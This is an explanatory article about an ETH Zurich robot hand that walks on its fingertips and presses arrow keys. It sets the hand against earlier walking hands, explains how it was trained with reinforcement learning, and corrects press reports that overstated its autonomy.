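# The walking robot hand that typed and played a video game

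## What was shown and the terms needed to follow it

In September 2026, three researchers at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland, published a paper and a video about a robot hand that has no arm and walks on its fingertips. Amirhossein Kazemipour, Hehui Zheng and Robert Katzschmann, of the university's Soft Robotics Lab, took a hand that the Chinese company WUJI sells ready-made, left its fingers unchanged, and fixed a battery, a motion sensor and a small computer to its back. The resulting ETH hand weighs 818 grams and runs untethered, meaning without a cable for power or data. It is laid out like a human hand, with four fingers of unequal length and a thumb off to one side, and it uses all five as legs.

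The hand crawls on these legs. The researchers filmed it on 14 surfaces, including wooden floor, metal grating, grass and gravel, while a person steered it with a gamepad. When they laid it on its side, it got back onto its fingertips in 21 of 25 attempts; in the other four, its fingers caught on one another. It also presses the arrow keys of a computer keyboard with some of its fingers while the rest hold it up. It played through two small levels of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, in this way, with a person choosing every move. It also walks up to a plastic cube four centimetres wide and pushes it to a target, guided by an overhead camera.

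These are separate demonstrations, and the hand does not walk to a keyboard and then start typing. Öz (2026), in *This Robotic Hand Walks on Its Fingers Like Thing*, notes that each skill has its own trained controller and that joining the skills into longer tasks is future work.

### From the preprint to the headlines

The paper appeared in mid-September as a preprint, a manuscript posted online before a journal has reviewed it. By the evening of 18 September, Фокин's *Рука андроида стала самостоятельной* (2026, "An android's hand has become independent") had described the paper on the Russian science site N+1 and embedded the video. Beckendorf's *Teaching A Robot Hand To Walk* (2026) followed a day later on Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists.

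A larger round of coverage began a week later. On 27 September, Futurism published Landymore's *Lord Have Mercy as Researchers Create Walking Disembodied Hand* (2026), and that night the Russian technology site iXBT published Darth Sahara's *Роботизированная кисть научилась ходить на собственных пальцах* (2026) ("A robotic hand has learned to walk on its own fingers"). The next day, HotHardware published Leong's *Creepy Robot Hand Crawls Across Desks, Types And Plays Retro PC Games* (2026), and TweakTown published *Researchers built a disembodied robotic hand that walks on its fingertips* (2026).

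The best-known report, DeGeurin's *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’* (2026), came out in Popular Science on 2 October, so the hand is often misdated to October 2026. The demonstration had already been online for two weeks. Coverage continued into November, when Öz published an article for ScienceAlert with comments from Kazemipour and Katzschmann.

Popular Science has written about two Swiss crawling hands, which is a second source of confusion. The other hand, described in *This robot hand can detach from its arm and crawl around*, comes from EPFL in Lausanne. According to EPFL's *Reversible, detachable robotic hand redefines dexterity*, it has up to six identical fingers, any two of which can work together like a finger and thumb. The ETH hand has the asymmetric layout of a human hand and does not yet detach.

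Reporters and researchers describe the keyboard test differently. Leong put both "Types" and "Plays" in his headline. TweakTown also used "types", and DeGeurin wrote in a subheading that the robot can type on a keyboard and play a video game. Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann write that the hand executes keyboard commands from an operator, the person who tells it which key to press. The keys were the four arrows, and the hand did not write text in any of the reported tests.

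The claim grew within a day. On the morning of 27 September, Landymore called the hand "autonomous" and mentioned in passing that it plays a game on a computer. About nine hours later, Darth Sahara, citing Futurism, wrote on iXBT that the hand had played a round of Sokoban independently, although an operator was involved in the laboratory.

Not everybody lost sight of that person. Фокин, the earliest of these reporters, wrote that the hand pressed the arrows in an order set by the operator. Beckendorf remarked that a hand without a camera cannot operate a keyboard by itself. In Spain, Luis A. (2026), in *ETH Zúrich crea una mano robótica que camina sobre sus dedos*, was the most explicit: the feat on show was the physical control of the keys by a hand that holds itself up, and solving the puzzle was no part of it. Öz, a month later, has the same division of labour in one sentence. So the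 careful versions came both first and last, and the loose ones are mostly in headlines and in the rush of late September. (Even Фокин's sober text sits under a title about independence.)

In the longer headline of IFLScience's *What If The Addams Family's "Thing" Was Real?* (2026), the hand creeps around the floor and plays golf, but the researchers do not report golf among their tests. The publicity material may well include a golfing scene, because Leong captioned one of ETH Zurich's pictures with a joke about a caddy. If so, the scene was made for fun and has no measurements.

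The reports also differ over what the hand is for. DeGeurin writes in his subheading that it "could help future humanoid robots", meaning robots with roughly the body plan of a person. The researchers have a wider class of machine in mind. In a passage Landymore quotes from their paper, they describe "a larger robot" that sets the hand down near a narrow opening and collects it afterwards, and Katzschmann told Öz that "a future robot" could do something similar. Neither description requires the larger machine to have legs, a head or a second arm, and Beckendorf gave a plain robot arm as an example. DeGeurin did have a reason to mention humanoids, since he reports that the researchers started from a hand designed for them. Фокин also introduced the work by way of humanoids, whose hands are usually fixed to the ends of their arms.

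### Joints, policies and rewards

An actuated joint is one with its own motor. The ETH hand has 20 of them, four in each finger and four in the thumb. The researchers' software sends each joint a target angle, and a position controller that came with the hand runs the motor to move the joint towards that angle. To make the hand walk, the software sends one set of 20 angles after another, each set slightly different from the last, in an order that moves the hand forward and keeps it from toppling.

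Roboticists call the program that computes these angles a policy. Here it is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with many adjustable numbers. According to Beckendorf, its inputs are the hand's state, the hand's previous movements and the current goal, such as walking forward or pressing a particular key. It outputs the next joint positions 50 times a second, which makes a thousand target angles every second. The researchers measured an average speed of 9.3 centimetres per second on a mat, at which the hand moves a little under two millimetres between one set of angles and the next. The network works much more like a reflex than like deliberation, and it contains no map of the room and no representation of what the game on the screen is about.

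The researchers found the numbers in the network through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An untrained policy sends out more or less arbitrary angles, so the hand flounders. A formula called the reward scores each moment of the attempt. The training program then adjusts the network to make movements that led to higher total scores more likely, and repeats the process until the score stops improving much.

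The reward is a number. As Öz explains, the ETH hand's score rose when it moved in the requested direction and fell when it rocked too much. In an invented example, each centimetre of progress adds one point and each degree of tilt subtracts 0.2 points. A lunge that gains three centimetres and tips the hand by 15 degrees scores 3 − 3 = 0, while a shuffle that gains two centimetres and tips it by two degrees scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Training under this rule favours the shuffle, although the lunge covers more ground. With a small enough penalty for tilt, it would favour the lunge. The researchers could therefore define good walking without specifying the steps. Фокин notes that they set no schedule for when each finger should lift and left the timing and length of each step to the network.

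Trial and error takes a great many trials, most of them bad, and a real hand would wear out long before a policy had learned much. The training therefore took place in a simulator, a program that calculates how a virtual copy of the hand would move, slip and fall, and where a fall does no damage. TweakTown identifies the simulator as Isaac Lab, from the chip maker NVIDIA. *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Peter Bentley on robots in general. He says they are good at recovering from a stumble because "they've done it a million times in simulation".

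The drawback is that a policy learns the simulator's physics, even where they are inaccurate. If the real joints respond more slowly than the virtual ones, or the real fingertips slide more easily, a gait that scored well in simulation may fail on the real hand. Kazemipour told Öz that the key to the work was carefully matching the simulation to the hardware and fitting the training to the shape of the hand.

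On the real robot, the policy relies on proprioception for walking and pressing keys. Proprioception is a robot's sensing of its own body, including its joint angles, tilt and rotation. People use the same sense, with different organs, when they touch their nose with their eyes shut. It is enough to notice and correct a lean or to hold a heading, but it gives no information about the surroundings. If somebody slid the keyboard two centimetres to the left, no reading on the hand would change until a finger came down in the wrong place, and possibly not even then. A person therefore has to line up the keyboard beforehand. The cube is harder still because it moves each time the hand touches it, so an overhead camera supplies the positions of the cube and the hand.

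### Why a pressing finger cannot carry weight

Pressing a key is among the easiest things a hand on an arm can do, but it is awkward for the ETH hand because its fingers are also its legs.

A fingertip supports the hand by staying in place and pushing down on the table. To press a key, it has to leave the table, move above the key, go down a few millimetres and come up again. Meanwhile, the other fingers must carry its share of the weight. The hand weighs about 8 newtons (its mass is 818 grams), so five fingers sharing the load evenly would carry 1.6 newtons each, and four would carry 2 newtons each, a quarter more. The actual shares are unequal because the fingers differ.

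A finger cannot support the hand and type at the same time. An ordinary keyboard key goes down under about half a newton, so a finger resting a fifth of the hand's weight on it would hold it down, and the computer would register one long press for as long as the hand stood there. To release the key, the finger has to stop bearing weight. A finger can switch between the two jobs, just as every finger alternates between standing and swinging when the hand walks.

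The hand also has to keep its balance. A string pulled tight around the fingertips on the table would enclose an area, and the hand can stand still without tipping only while its centre of mass is above that area. Lifting a finger usually removes a corner of the area, so if the centre of mass is near that corner, the hand has to lean the other way first. When the lifted finger then presses a key, the key pushes up slightly on the hand where it has just lost support. Öz invites readers to stand their own fingertips on a table and lift one. The other fingers do keep the hand steady, but with help from the arm.

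Luis A. correctly concludes that balance is part of manipulation for this machine. In self-supported manipulation, some fingers act on an object while the others hold the hand up, so the policy has to control both tasks with the same 20 joints. A hand bolted to an arm doesn't have to balance, because the arm takes the hand's weight and the push of the key, leaving all five fingers free to work.

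## A standalone hand: its hardware and the walking hands before it

People can call a robot hand "standalone" because it is untethered, self-contained, or detachable. An untethered hand runs without a cable, a self-contained hand carries its own power supply and does its own computing, and a detachable hand can leave an arm and return to it. A hand can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a battery-powered hand that gets every joint angle by radio from a desktop computer is untethered but not self-contained, and a hand that never had an arm can still be both.

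The ETH hand described in *Fingers as Legs* (Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann, 2026) is untethered when it crawls or presses keys. It carries its own battery and runs its trained networks on its own computer. When it crawls, its only outside input is steering from a gamepad, sent over a dedicated 2.4 GHz radio link. Gait control does not use Wi-Fi, so a network failure should not stop the hand mid-step. When it presses keys, the operator only chooses the key. The keyboard signals each press to a computer, but the researchers use these signals only to score the test and do not feed them to the policy.

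For pushing the cube, the policy still runs on the hand but depends on the overhead camera, which tracks the cube and a marker on the hand's back.

Nobody has shown the ETH hand coming off an arm or going back onto one, and the larger robot that would carry it is only a proposal by Kazemipour and colleagues. Leong describes the researchers training a hand "to operate away from its robotic arm", and DeGeurin calls it "detached", so readers could easily think it had been removed from an arm. MYBOTSHOP's *Wuji Robotic Hand v1.0*, a reseller's product page, lists an adapter for the WUJI hand with a safety chain and a twist-lock that releases the hand under a heavy impact. This protects the hand in a crash, but the page mentions no way for the adapter to pick the hand up again.

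### The commercial hand

The researchers report that the bare WUJI hand weighs 738 grams. Sellers give different figures. MYBOTSHOP lists under 600 grams for the "skeleton", which presumably excludes some parts. Humanoid.Guide's *WUJI Hand* lists 0.9 kilograms and dimensions of 50 centimetres in every direction. Those dimensions may be for the shipping box, since the hand is about 20 centimetres long, the size of an adult's.

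The price is just as uncertain. Silicon Valley Robotics Center, another reseller, lists the hand from $5,500 on its page *Wuji Dexterous Hand* but from $16,000 on a second page. Humanoid.Guide also gives $16,000, while MYBOTSHOP quotes only on request. The higher figure is probably safer to plan with, since two listings agree on it.

Each of the 20 joints has a small brushless motor inside the finger. Many other robot hands use tendons, cords that run through the fingers and bend them when a motor pulls. According to MYBOTSHOP, a fingertip can press with about 15 newtons. That is about nine times a finger's even share of the hand's weight, so the fingers should be more than strong enough for standing. WUJI built the hand for holding things, not walking, and MYBOTSHOP also rates the mechanism for more than 300,000 grasps. If a step wore the joints as much as a grasp does, a finger taking two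 steps a second would reach that number after about 42 hours of walking. Nobody has measured the wear, however, and a step may be gentler or harsher than a grasp.

Kazemipour and colleagues describe the joints as non-backdrivable, meaning that the motor can turn the joint but a force on the joint cannot turn the motor. Humanoid.Guide calls this "self-locking." A car's screw jack works the same way, since turning the handle lifts the car but the car's weight doesn't spin the handle back. This helps a hand that stands on its fingers, because they don't sag under load and, in principle, need little power to hold a posture. The disadvantage is that a locked joint passes the shock of an impact on to the gears and the rest of the hand, whereas a human finger that hits a table too hard bends a little and softens the blow.

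(The sellers also advertise the joints as "direct drive", which normally means a motor that turns a joint without gears. Such a joint moves freely when somebody pushes it, so the phrase must have a looser sense here, probably just that the motor sits in the finger. The two angle sensors that MYBOTSHOP lists for each joint, one on the input side and one on the output side, also suggest that there are gears between them.)

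The hand has no sense of touch. Humanoid.Guide lists no tactile or force sensors, and the researchers added none to the fingertips. They measure motor current, which could give a rough idea of how hard a finger is pushing, but they use it only for safety checks. The policy therefore can't directly sense which fingers are on the ground and has to rely on proprioception and its own recent commands.

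### The module on its back

Everything the researchers added sits on the back of the hand and weighs 80 grams, about a tenth of the finished machine. The module has three main parts. The computer is a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 W, a cheap bare circuit board not much larger than a stick of chewing gum. The motion sensor, a BNO085, measures rotation and the direction of gravity, so it can detect when the hand leans or turns. A four-cell lithium-polymer battery, the kind used in hobby drones, supplies the electricity.

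Such a small computer is enough because the policy is small. The crawling network takes in 392 numbers, passes them through layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and outputs 20 numbers, one for each joint. It has about 370,000 adjustable numbers, which take up roughly 1.5 megabytes. Running it 50 times a second takes about 18 million multiplications a second, and the Pi's processor has four cores that each run at a billion cycles a second. The heavy computing happened during training, on other machines.

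Kazemipour and colleagues give no battery life, an odd omission for a machine that is meant to go somewhere and come back. The battery can weigh at most about 70 grams, since the computer and sensor also count towards the 80 grams. Lithium-polymer cells typically store 150 to 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so this one probably holds less than 14 watt-hours, somewhat less than the battery of a large phone. How long that lasts depends on how much power the motors draw, which the researchers do not report either. One keyboard test ran for 72.5 seconds, so the battery lasts at least that long, and surely a good deal longer.

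### One command on its way to a motor

Suppose the hand is walking, and the current target for one joint of the index finger is 30 degrees. The policy does not choose the next angle from scratch. It puts out a number, call it *a*, that says how far to shift the old target, and the software applies the formula

new target = old target + 0.060 × tanh(*a*),

with the angles in radians. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so however extreme the policy's output, the target can shift by no more than 0.060 radians, or 3.4 degrees. If *a* is 0.5, tanh(*a*) is about 0.46, the shift is about 1.6 degrees, and the new target is 31.6 degrees. A fiftieth of a second later the policy shifts it again. At full stretch the target can move by about 170 degrees a second.

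The researchers used smaller limits for more delicate work, 0.040 radians for pushing the cube and 0.028 for pressing keys. A typing finger's target can therefore move at most 80 degrees a second, less than half as fast as a walking finger's.

The software next checks that the new target is within the joint's range. A driver program passes it to the hand over a serial connection. The driver runs 500 times a second, or ten times for each policy decision.

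Inside the hand, WUJI's own firmware first smooths the target with a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. The researchers set the filter's cutoff to 3 hertz, so a target that swings back and forth three times a second comes out at about 70 percent of its original size, and faster swings come out smaller. A sudden jump comes out as a gradual rise. With the simplest filter of this kind, the smoothed target takes about a twentieth of a second to cover the first 63 percent of the distance. The filter makes the motor commands less jerky, but it also makes the fingers always lag behind the policy, and the training has to account for that lag.

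The built-in position controller compares the smoothed target with the joint's measured angle and sends current through the motor to reduce the difference. The researchers kept the controller's factory settings and limited each joint to 1.0 ampere. Current determines how hard a motor can push, so a stuck finger pushes no harder than that limit allows. A separate safety program monitors the radio link, the electrical limits and the tilt of the hand.

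The policy sets a target position for each joint, and WUJI's controller determines how hard to push. The researchers describe this as keeping the hand's position controller. They could use an off-the-shelf hand because they didn't need to control its motors directly.

### Earlier hands that walked

The human hand has an awkward shape for walking. Most legged robots have matching legs on the left and right, but a human hand isn't symmetrical. Engineers who wanted fingers to serve as legs had mostly avoided this problem by building designs that weren't shaped like a human hand.

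The German Aerospace Center (DLR) used robot fingers as legs, without the rest of the hand. Its robotics institute had never built a walking robot and wanted to make its first one mainly from parts it already had, including the fingers of a robot hand called DLR-Hand II. In *The DLR-Crawler*, Görner, Wimböck and colleagues (2008) worked out that such a finger could make a stride of up to ten centimetres. They mounted six identical fingers around an aluminium frame, like an insect's legs. They chose six because the fingers have no springs to absorb a hard landing, so the robot needed a gait that kept it stable at every moment. Six legs, unlike five, can be split into two groups of three, so that three stand in a triangle while the other three swing forward, and then they swap.

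The DLR-Crawler weighed 3.5 kilograms, more than four times as much as the ETH hand. It reached 20 centimetres a second, about twice the ETH hand's average speed, and easily carried three-kilogram loads. It also had a torque sensor in every joint and a force sensor in every foot, which the ETH hand lacks. Its controller used their readings to make the legs behave as if they had springs, which helped when the robot walked over gravel with a gait meant for flat floors.

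The DLR robot was not standalone in any of the three senses. It drew power from an external 24-volt supply and took commands from an external computer, and its cables kept it within ten metres of both. Yet it became more independent than the ETH hand in one respect. DLR's *Crawler*, the institute's page about the robot, describes how it later used a stereo camera to judge the terrain and plan its own path to a goal. The ETH hand has no cable, but a person steers it. Landymore calls the ETH hand "autonomous" and describes it as supporting its weight all by itself. It does, but it is not autonomous in the DLR sense of choosing its own route.

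The researchers at EPFL presented their robotic hand in the journal Nature Communications in January 2026, eight months before the ETH preprint. Instead of copying the human hand, they arranged identical fingers evenly around a round palm. In Euronews' *This robotic hand crawls away, grabs objects and reattaches* (2026), one of them, Kunpeng Yao, calls the human hand's lack of symmetry a flaw, and his colleague Aude Billard asks why a hand should have only one thumb. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026), a press summary from the journal's publisher, describes a five-fingered version and a six-fingered one, and a palm 16 centimetres across. The finger joints bend both ways, so either side of the hand can serve as the palm. Smithsonian magazine's *This Detachable Robotic Hand Can Scurry Around and Grasp Objects* describes a test in which the hand held a mustard bottle on one side and bent its spare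 fingers backwards to pick up a can of chips on the other.

Kazemipour and colleagues note that the EPFL hand's gaits came from a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It tries many candidate gaits, keeps the ones that crawl best, mixes and slightly alters them to get a new batch, and starts again. The result is a cycle of movements for the hand to repeat. The ETH policy computes each movement from the latest sensor readings, with no built-in cycle.

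The EPFL hand can also detach from its arm and reattach itself, which the ETH hand cannot yet do. Live Science's *Creepy robotic hand detaches at the wrist before scurrying away* reports that magnets line up the two halves, and a small motor then drives a bolt that locks them together. Without the bolt, the magnets might give way when the hand lifts something heavy. According to Nature Asia, the hand retrieved up to three objects one after another and reattached itself without dropping them. Live Science's figure of four refers to the objects that the hand can grasp at once. The hand also reproduced 33 types of human grasp and held objects of up to two kilograms.

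Smithsonian magazine quoted two outside roboticists on the design. Matei Ciocarlie of Columbia University admired how far the designers got by ignoring the human model. Nancy Pollard of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that a finger that bends both ways may not press as hard as a human one, and she saw little evidence of the fingers moving an object around once they held it. Her second point applies more strongly to the ETH hand, which has not picked anything up in its published tests.

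### Two hands that left human-shaped bodies, or became them

The next two machines have confusingly similar names. The University of Tokyo's Handoid is a hand that detaches from a humanoid robot. Handroid, from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and Stanford University, is a hand that changes into a humanoid robot.

*Handoid* (Shimobayashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid robot with a human-like hand that can detach from the body and walk away. A person controls the humanoid remotely, as a kind of second body. The hand walks semi-autonomously, and its movements come from machine learning, as they do at ETH. The machine won an audience award at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference.

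In SIGGRAPH's interview *Achieving Life Beyond Physical Limits* (2025), Handoid's makers describe two difficulties that any detachable hand will have. Stable walking called for a sturdier structure, but the extra weight made walking harder, and they needed a long time to find a balance. The wrist joint also had to release reliably at a chosen moment and never at any other, since a hand that drops off while the humanoid is working would be worse than one that doesn't come off at all. They solved this with a new magnetic mechanism. The published accounts give few measurements, and no walking speed or success rate, so it is hard to say how well Handoid walked compared with the ETH hand.

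*Handroid* (Li, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) describes a single robot body that works as a hand and changes into a small humanoid to walk. It is 33 centimetres tall, weighs 2.05 kilograms and has 27 motorized joints. As a hand, it uses 20 of them, four per finger. To become a humanoid, it slides two of its fingers along rails to new positions. The thumb becomes the head, the index and little fingers become the arms, and the middle and ring fingers become the legs. The humanoid also has hip and ankle joints that the hand doesn't use, and the leg fingers have stronger motors. The hand's asymmetry hardly matters for walking because the two legs match.

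Handroid is held to its arm by an electromagnet, which, when the current is on, grips a plate on the robot with a force of about 180 newtons, nine times the robot's weight. In the longest demonstration, Handroid changed from hand to humanoid while attached to a robot arm, let go, walked around an obstacle and pushed a box to within the arm's reach. It then lay down, changed back into a hand, docked again, picked up a bottle and put it in the box. No other machine described here has walked, docked and grasped in so long a sequence. In a separate test, Handroid tried to grasp ten objects ten times each and succeeded in 72 of the 100 attempts, ranging from five out of ten with a spray bottle to nine out of ten with a tube of chips.

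Handroid's walking is less impressive than the sequence suggests, because the real robot played back movements that a person had composed pose by pose. Li and colleagues tested their learned walking policies only in simulation. They designed Handroid to run on batteries, but they list disturbance from cables as a limitation and wireless operation as future work.

### A hand left as its maker built it

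The ETH hand was therefore not the first hand to walk, and probably not the first human-shaped one, since Handoid came a year earlier. Kazemipour and colleagues cite all four of these machines and make the narrower claim that they combined untethered walking with self-supported manipulation on a commercial hand, without changing its unequal fingers. The DLR engineers had rearranged the fingers, and the EPFL researchers had designed new ones. The Tokyo group had to trade strength against weight in the hand's structure, and Handroid changes shape before it starts walking.

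Because the ETH researchers left the WUJI hand itself unchanged, a laboratory that already owns one could in principle copy the machine by adding 80 grams of inexpensive electronics, and the fingers would still be the ones that WUJI designed for gripping. MYBOTSHOP gives the hand's maximum grip load as 10 kilograms, five times what the EPFL hand has held. But that is a seller's figure for a firmly supported hand, and the ETH researchers have not tested whether theirs can hold anything while it stands or walks. The ETH hand so far has no results for grasping or docking, while EPFL and Handroid have results for both.

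The decision also ruled out the easiest way to simplify walking, which is to place the fingers where they balance the hand best. The ETH researchers had to accept five fingertips, each with a different reach, and a palm that rests at a tilt, so the training had to compensate for any awkwardness in the shape.

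## How the hand learned to stand and step on unequal fingers

Roboticists use the term support polygon for the area inside a string looped around the fingertips on the ground. Görner and colleagues define it more exactly as the shape spanned by the points where the feet touch the ground, projected straight down onto a level plane. The further the robot's centre of mass is from the polygon's nearest edge, the more the robot can lean or be pushed before it tips. When the robot is moving, its centre of mass can briefly leave the polygon, as a person's does in walking, if the robot gets a foot down in time.

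The builder of a four-legged robot can get a large support polygon by putting a leg near each corner of the body. The DLR engineers had six legs to place, and they used an optimization program to choose the body's dimensions. The program searched for a shape that kept the middle of the robot far from the polygon's edge throughout each stride without overloading any leg. The engineers still had to compromise, because setting the legs wide apart makes a robot steadier but less mobile.

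The positions of the ETH hand's legs were already fixed, with four fingers side by side and the thumb alone on its side of the palm. Lifting the thumb therefore removes a large part of the support polygon, while lifting the middle finger probably removes very little because it has a neighbour on each side. The fingers also differ in reach, so a comfortable stride for the middle finger may be too long for the little one. Görner and colleagues expected even a robot with six equal fingers to need extra coordination between its legs, because a finger covers much less ground than the legs of most walking robots.

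The tilted palm causes a different problem. A robot's software usually describes directions relative to the robot's body, but this robot's body slopes when it stands normally. If the slope were 15 degrees (an invented figure), a command to move a fingertip four centimetres "forward" along the palm would also move it about a centimetre up or down.

Another advantage of a four-legged robot is that its left half mirrors its right half. When a simulated quadruped finds a good way to turn left, the training program can swap left and right in the record to get a valid example of turning right. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) notes that this doubles the information the program can learn from.

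In *Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (2024), Mittal, Rudin and colleagues compared two ways of using symmetry in training. One adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data. The other, a mirror loss, penalizes the network when its response to a mirrored situation isn't the mirror image of its original response. They tested both on four simulated tasks, including a quadruped climbing a box and a three-fingered robot turning a cube. The mirrored copies gave the highest scores and the fastest learning. *GeCCo* (2025) describes a quadruped policy with nearly the same training settings as the ETH hand's, and mirrored copies improved its performance too.

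Neither method works for the ETH hand, as Kazemipour and colleagues point out, because the mirror image of a right hand is a left hand. A mirrored record would describe a machine that the researchers were not training. The ETH policy therefore had to learn left and right turns separately, with nothing to keep them alike. Mittal and colleagues observed that further training tends to magnify such differences once they arise.

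### One control step

Every ETH policy takes in the same 46 inputs at each control step, which lasts a fiftieth of a second. Twenty are the joint angles, measured from fixed reference angles. Three give the direction of gravity, three give the hand's speed of rotation, and the last 20 are the network's own previous output. The walking policy also gets three commands: the requested forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turning.

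A single snapshot does not show motion, so the software gives the network the latest eight samples of each of these 49 numbers, 392 numbers in total. The samples span only 0.14 seconds, but that is enough to work out how fast each joint is moving and perhaps whether a finger is touching something. They include both the commands to a joint and the joint's response, so they show when a joint lags more than usual, which may mean it is pushing against the floor.

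Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies the 392 numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the total *x* is positive, the unit outputs *x*. If it is negative, the unit outputs e^*x* − 1, which never falls below −1. The next layer does the same with the results of the first, and so on until the final layer produces 20 numbers. Without the separate rule for negative totals, all the layers together would amount to one weighted sum, and the policy could not correct a lean differently when a finger is up than when it is down.

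Each of these 20 numbers shifts the previous target of one joint by at most 0.060 radians, so an output of zero leaves the target unchanged. In *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022), an output of zero instead sends every leg of a four-legged robot back to its normal position. The ETH hand's policy has to learn to return a stray finger to its normal position, because the formula doesn't do this automatically.

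### Proximal policy optimization

The researchers adjusted the network's weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017).

PPO needs some randomness during training so that the program can compare how slightly different movements turn out in the same situation. Usually, the network outputs the centres of bell curves, and the program draws each actual output from its curve. It then compares the results using the advantage, which is the reward that followed an action minus the reward the program had predicted at that point. Later rewards count for less. With the researchers' discount of 0.99 per step, a reward one second (50 steps) later counts for 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, of its full value. Training should make actions with a positive advantage more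 likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The hard part is deciding how much more or less likely. A batch of experience is informative only about the policy that produced it, or about one very like it. If the program changes the network too far on the strength of one batch, the hand may lose the ability to stand, and the next batch will consist mostly of falls. PPO therefore keeps track of a ratio *r*, the probability of an action under the new network divided by its probability under the old one. For an action with advantage *A*, the program tries to increase

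min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A* ),

where "clip" replaces any *r* below 0.8 with 0.8 and any *r* above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 2. Making it 20 percent more likely raises the expression from 2 to 2.4. Making it 50 percent more likely would raise it to 3 without the clip, but the formula uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, which is still 2.4, so the larger change brings no further gain. If the advantage is instead −2 and an update accidentally makes the action 50 percent more likely, the unclipped value is −3 and the clipped value is −2.4. The formula uses −3, so the clip does not reduce the penalty for making a bad action more likely.

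Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. With a clip range of 0.2, which the ETH researchers also used, the average score was 0.82. Without any clip it was −0.39, worse than random movement, because training went very badly on one task. The method has since spread well beyond robots, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same formula before proposing a replacement.

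PPO discards each batch after use, so it needs a lot of experience. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once on one graphics processor and trained a quadruped to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Kazemipour and colleagues simulated 4,096 hands in parallel. For each batch, every hand moved for 24 time steps, slightly less than half a second, which produced 98,304 samples in total, or about 33 minutes of experience. The program went through the batch five times, a quarter at a time, making 20 small adjustments to the network before it collected new data.

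After 8,000 updates, each simulated hand had practised for 64 minutes, which adds up to about half a year across all of them. The researchers then ran another 5,000 updates to adapt the policy to the weight of the module on the hand's back and to different contact conditions. They do not report how long the training took in real time. *GeCCo* trained its quadruped policy for 12,000 updates in about 15 hours on one graphics card, also with 4,096 simulated robots, so about a day is a reasonable guess.

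Each attempt lasted up to 20 seconds but ended early if the palm touched the ground, or if the hand rolled by more than 35 degrees or pitched by more than 30. The commands set speeds of up to 16 centimetres per second forwards and to either side, and turns of up to about 26 degrees per second. None included walking backwards, so the hand never practised it.

The expected reward needed to calculate the advantage comes from a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. The critic receives everything the policy gets, plus the hand's true motion, the torque in each joint and the force on each fingertip. A simulator computes all of these anyway, but the real hand has no sensors for fingertip force, so a policy that relied on it would not work on the hardware. The critic can use this information because it only evaluates training attempts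 and is not copied to the hand.

Suppose a finger slips, the policy makes a sensible correction, and the hand falls anyway. Because the critic receives the fingertip forces, its estimate of future reward can drop as soon as the finger slips. The estimate then already accounts for much of the fall, so training penalizes the correction only slightly.

### A place for every finger

Most of this recipe is standard. Even the layer sizes of 512, 256 and 128 are the same as in *Walk These Ways* and *GeCCo*. But the ETH researchers designed the reward around the hand.

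Margolis and Agrawal write that gaits learned by rewarding speed alone have not been shown to carry over to real robots, so designers add reward terms for the style of movement. For four-legged robots, these terms often set a schedule for the feet. In *Walk These Ways*, a clock gives each foot alternating periods on the ground and in the air. The robot loses points if a foot presses on the ground when it should be in the air, or slides when it should be on the ground. A rule called the Raibert heuristic computes where each foot should land for the requested speed. By changing the timing offsets between the feet, a person can switch the robot from a trot to a bound, or to a pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground together.

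Such a timetable is easy to write for four similar legs because good gaits are already known. Four unequal fingers and a thumb have no established gaits, so Kazemipour and colleagues specified a place for each fingertip but not the timing.

The researchers first let a simulated hand settle for four seconds, with fixed joint targets and the 80-gram module on its back, and recorded its posture. From this posture they computed a fixed rotation that treats the sloping palm as level and defines "forward" as the direction from the palm towards the four fingers. All commands and fingertip positions use these corrected directions, so the hand's normal slope counts as zero tilt. If the hand leans ten degrees away from its normal stance, the corrected axes lean by ten degrees too.

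The program also stores each fingertip's position in the normal stance, *p**, relative to the body. During training it compares this with the fingertip's current position *p* and adds up, over the five fingertips,

(*p* − *p**)ᵀ *W* (*p* − *p**), with *W* = diag(0.25, 1, 1).

If a fingertip is off by *x* metres forwards or backwards, *y* metres sideways and *z* metres up or down, this expression equals 0.25*x*² + *y*² + *z*². The researchers multiply the total by −30 and add it to the reward as a term they call the footprint objective.

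The penalty for a fingertip two centimetres too far to the side is 30 × 0.02² = 0.012. The penalty for the same distance forwards is a quarter of that, 0.003. Since the penalty grows with the square of the distance, it also reaches 0.012 when the fingertip is four centimetres too far forward.

These numbers are small next to the reward for following the commanded speed, which can reach 1. If that reward has the usual bell shape, exp(−(error/width)²), with the researchers' width of 10 centimetres per second, a hand that stands still when told to walk at 10 centimetres per second gets 0.37 and loses 0.63. The footprint objective is therefore too weak to make standing still worthwhile. It becomes strong only when several fingers are far out of place. For example, five fingertips that are each ten centimetres too far out to the side would bring a penalty of 1.5.

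The stored places move with the body, so as the hand moves forward, a planted fingertip falls further behind its place and the penalty rises. Lifting the finger and swinging it forward lowers the penalty again, which favors stepping, though the formula does not specify when to step. The formula also works for unequal fingers because the program compares each fingertip only with its own place. A thumb that normally stands off to one side adds no penalty by being there.

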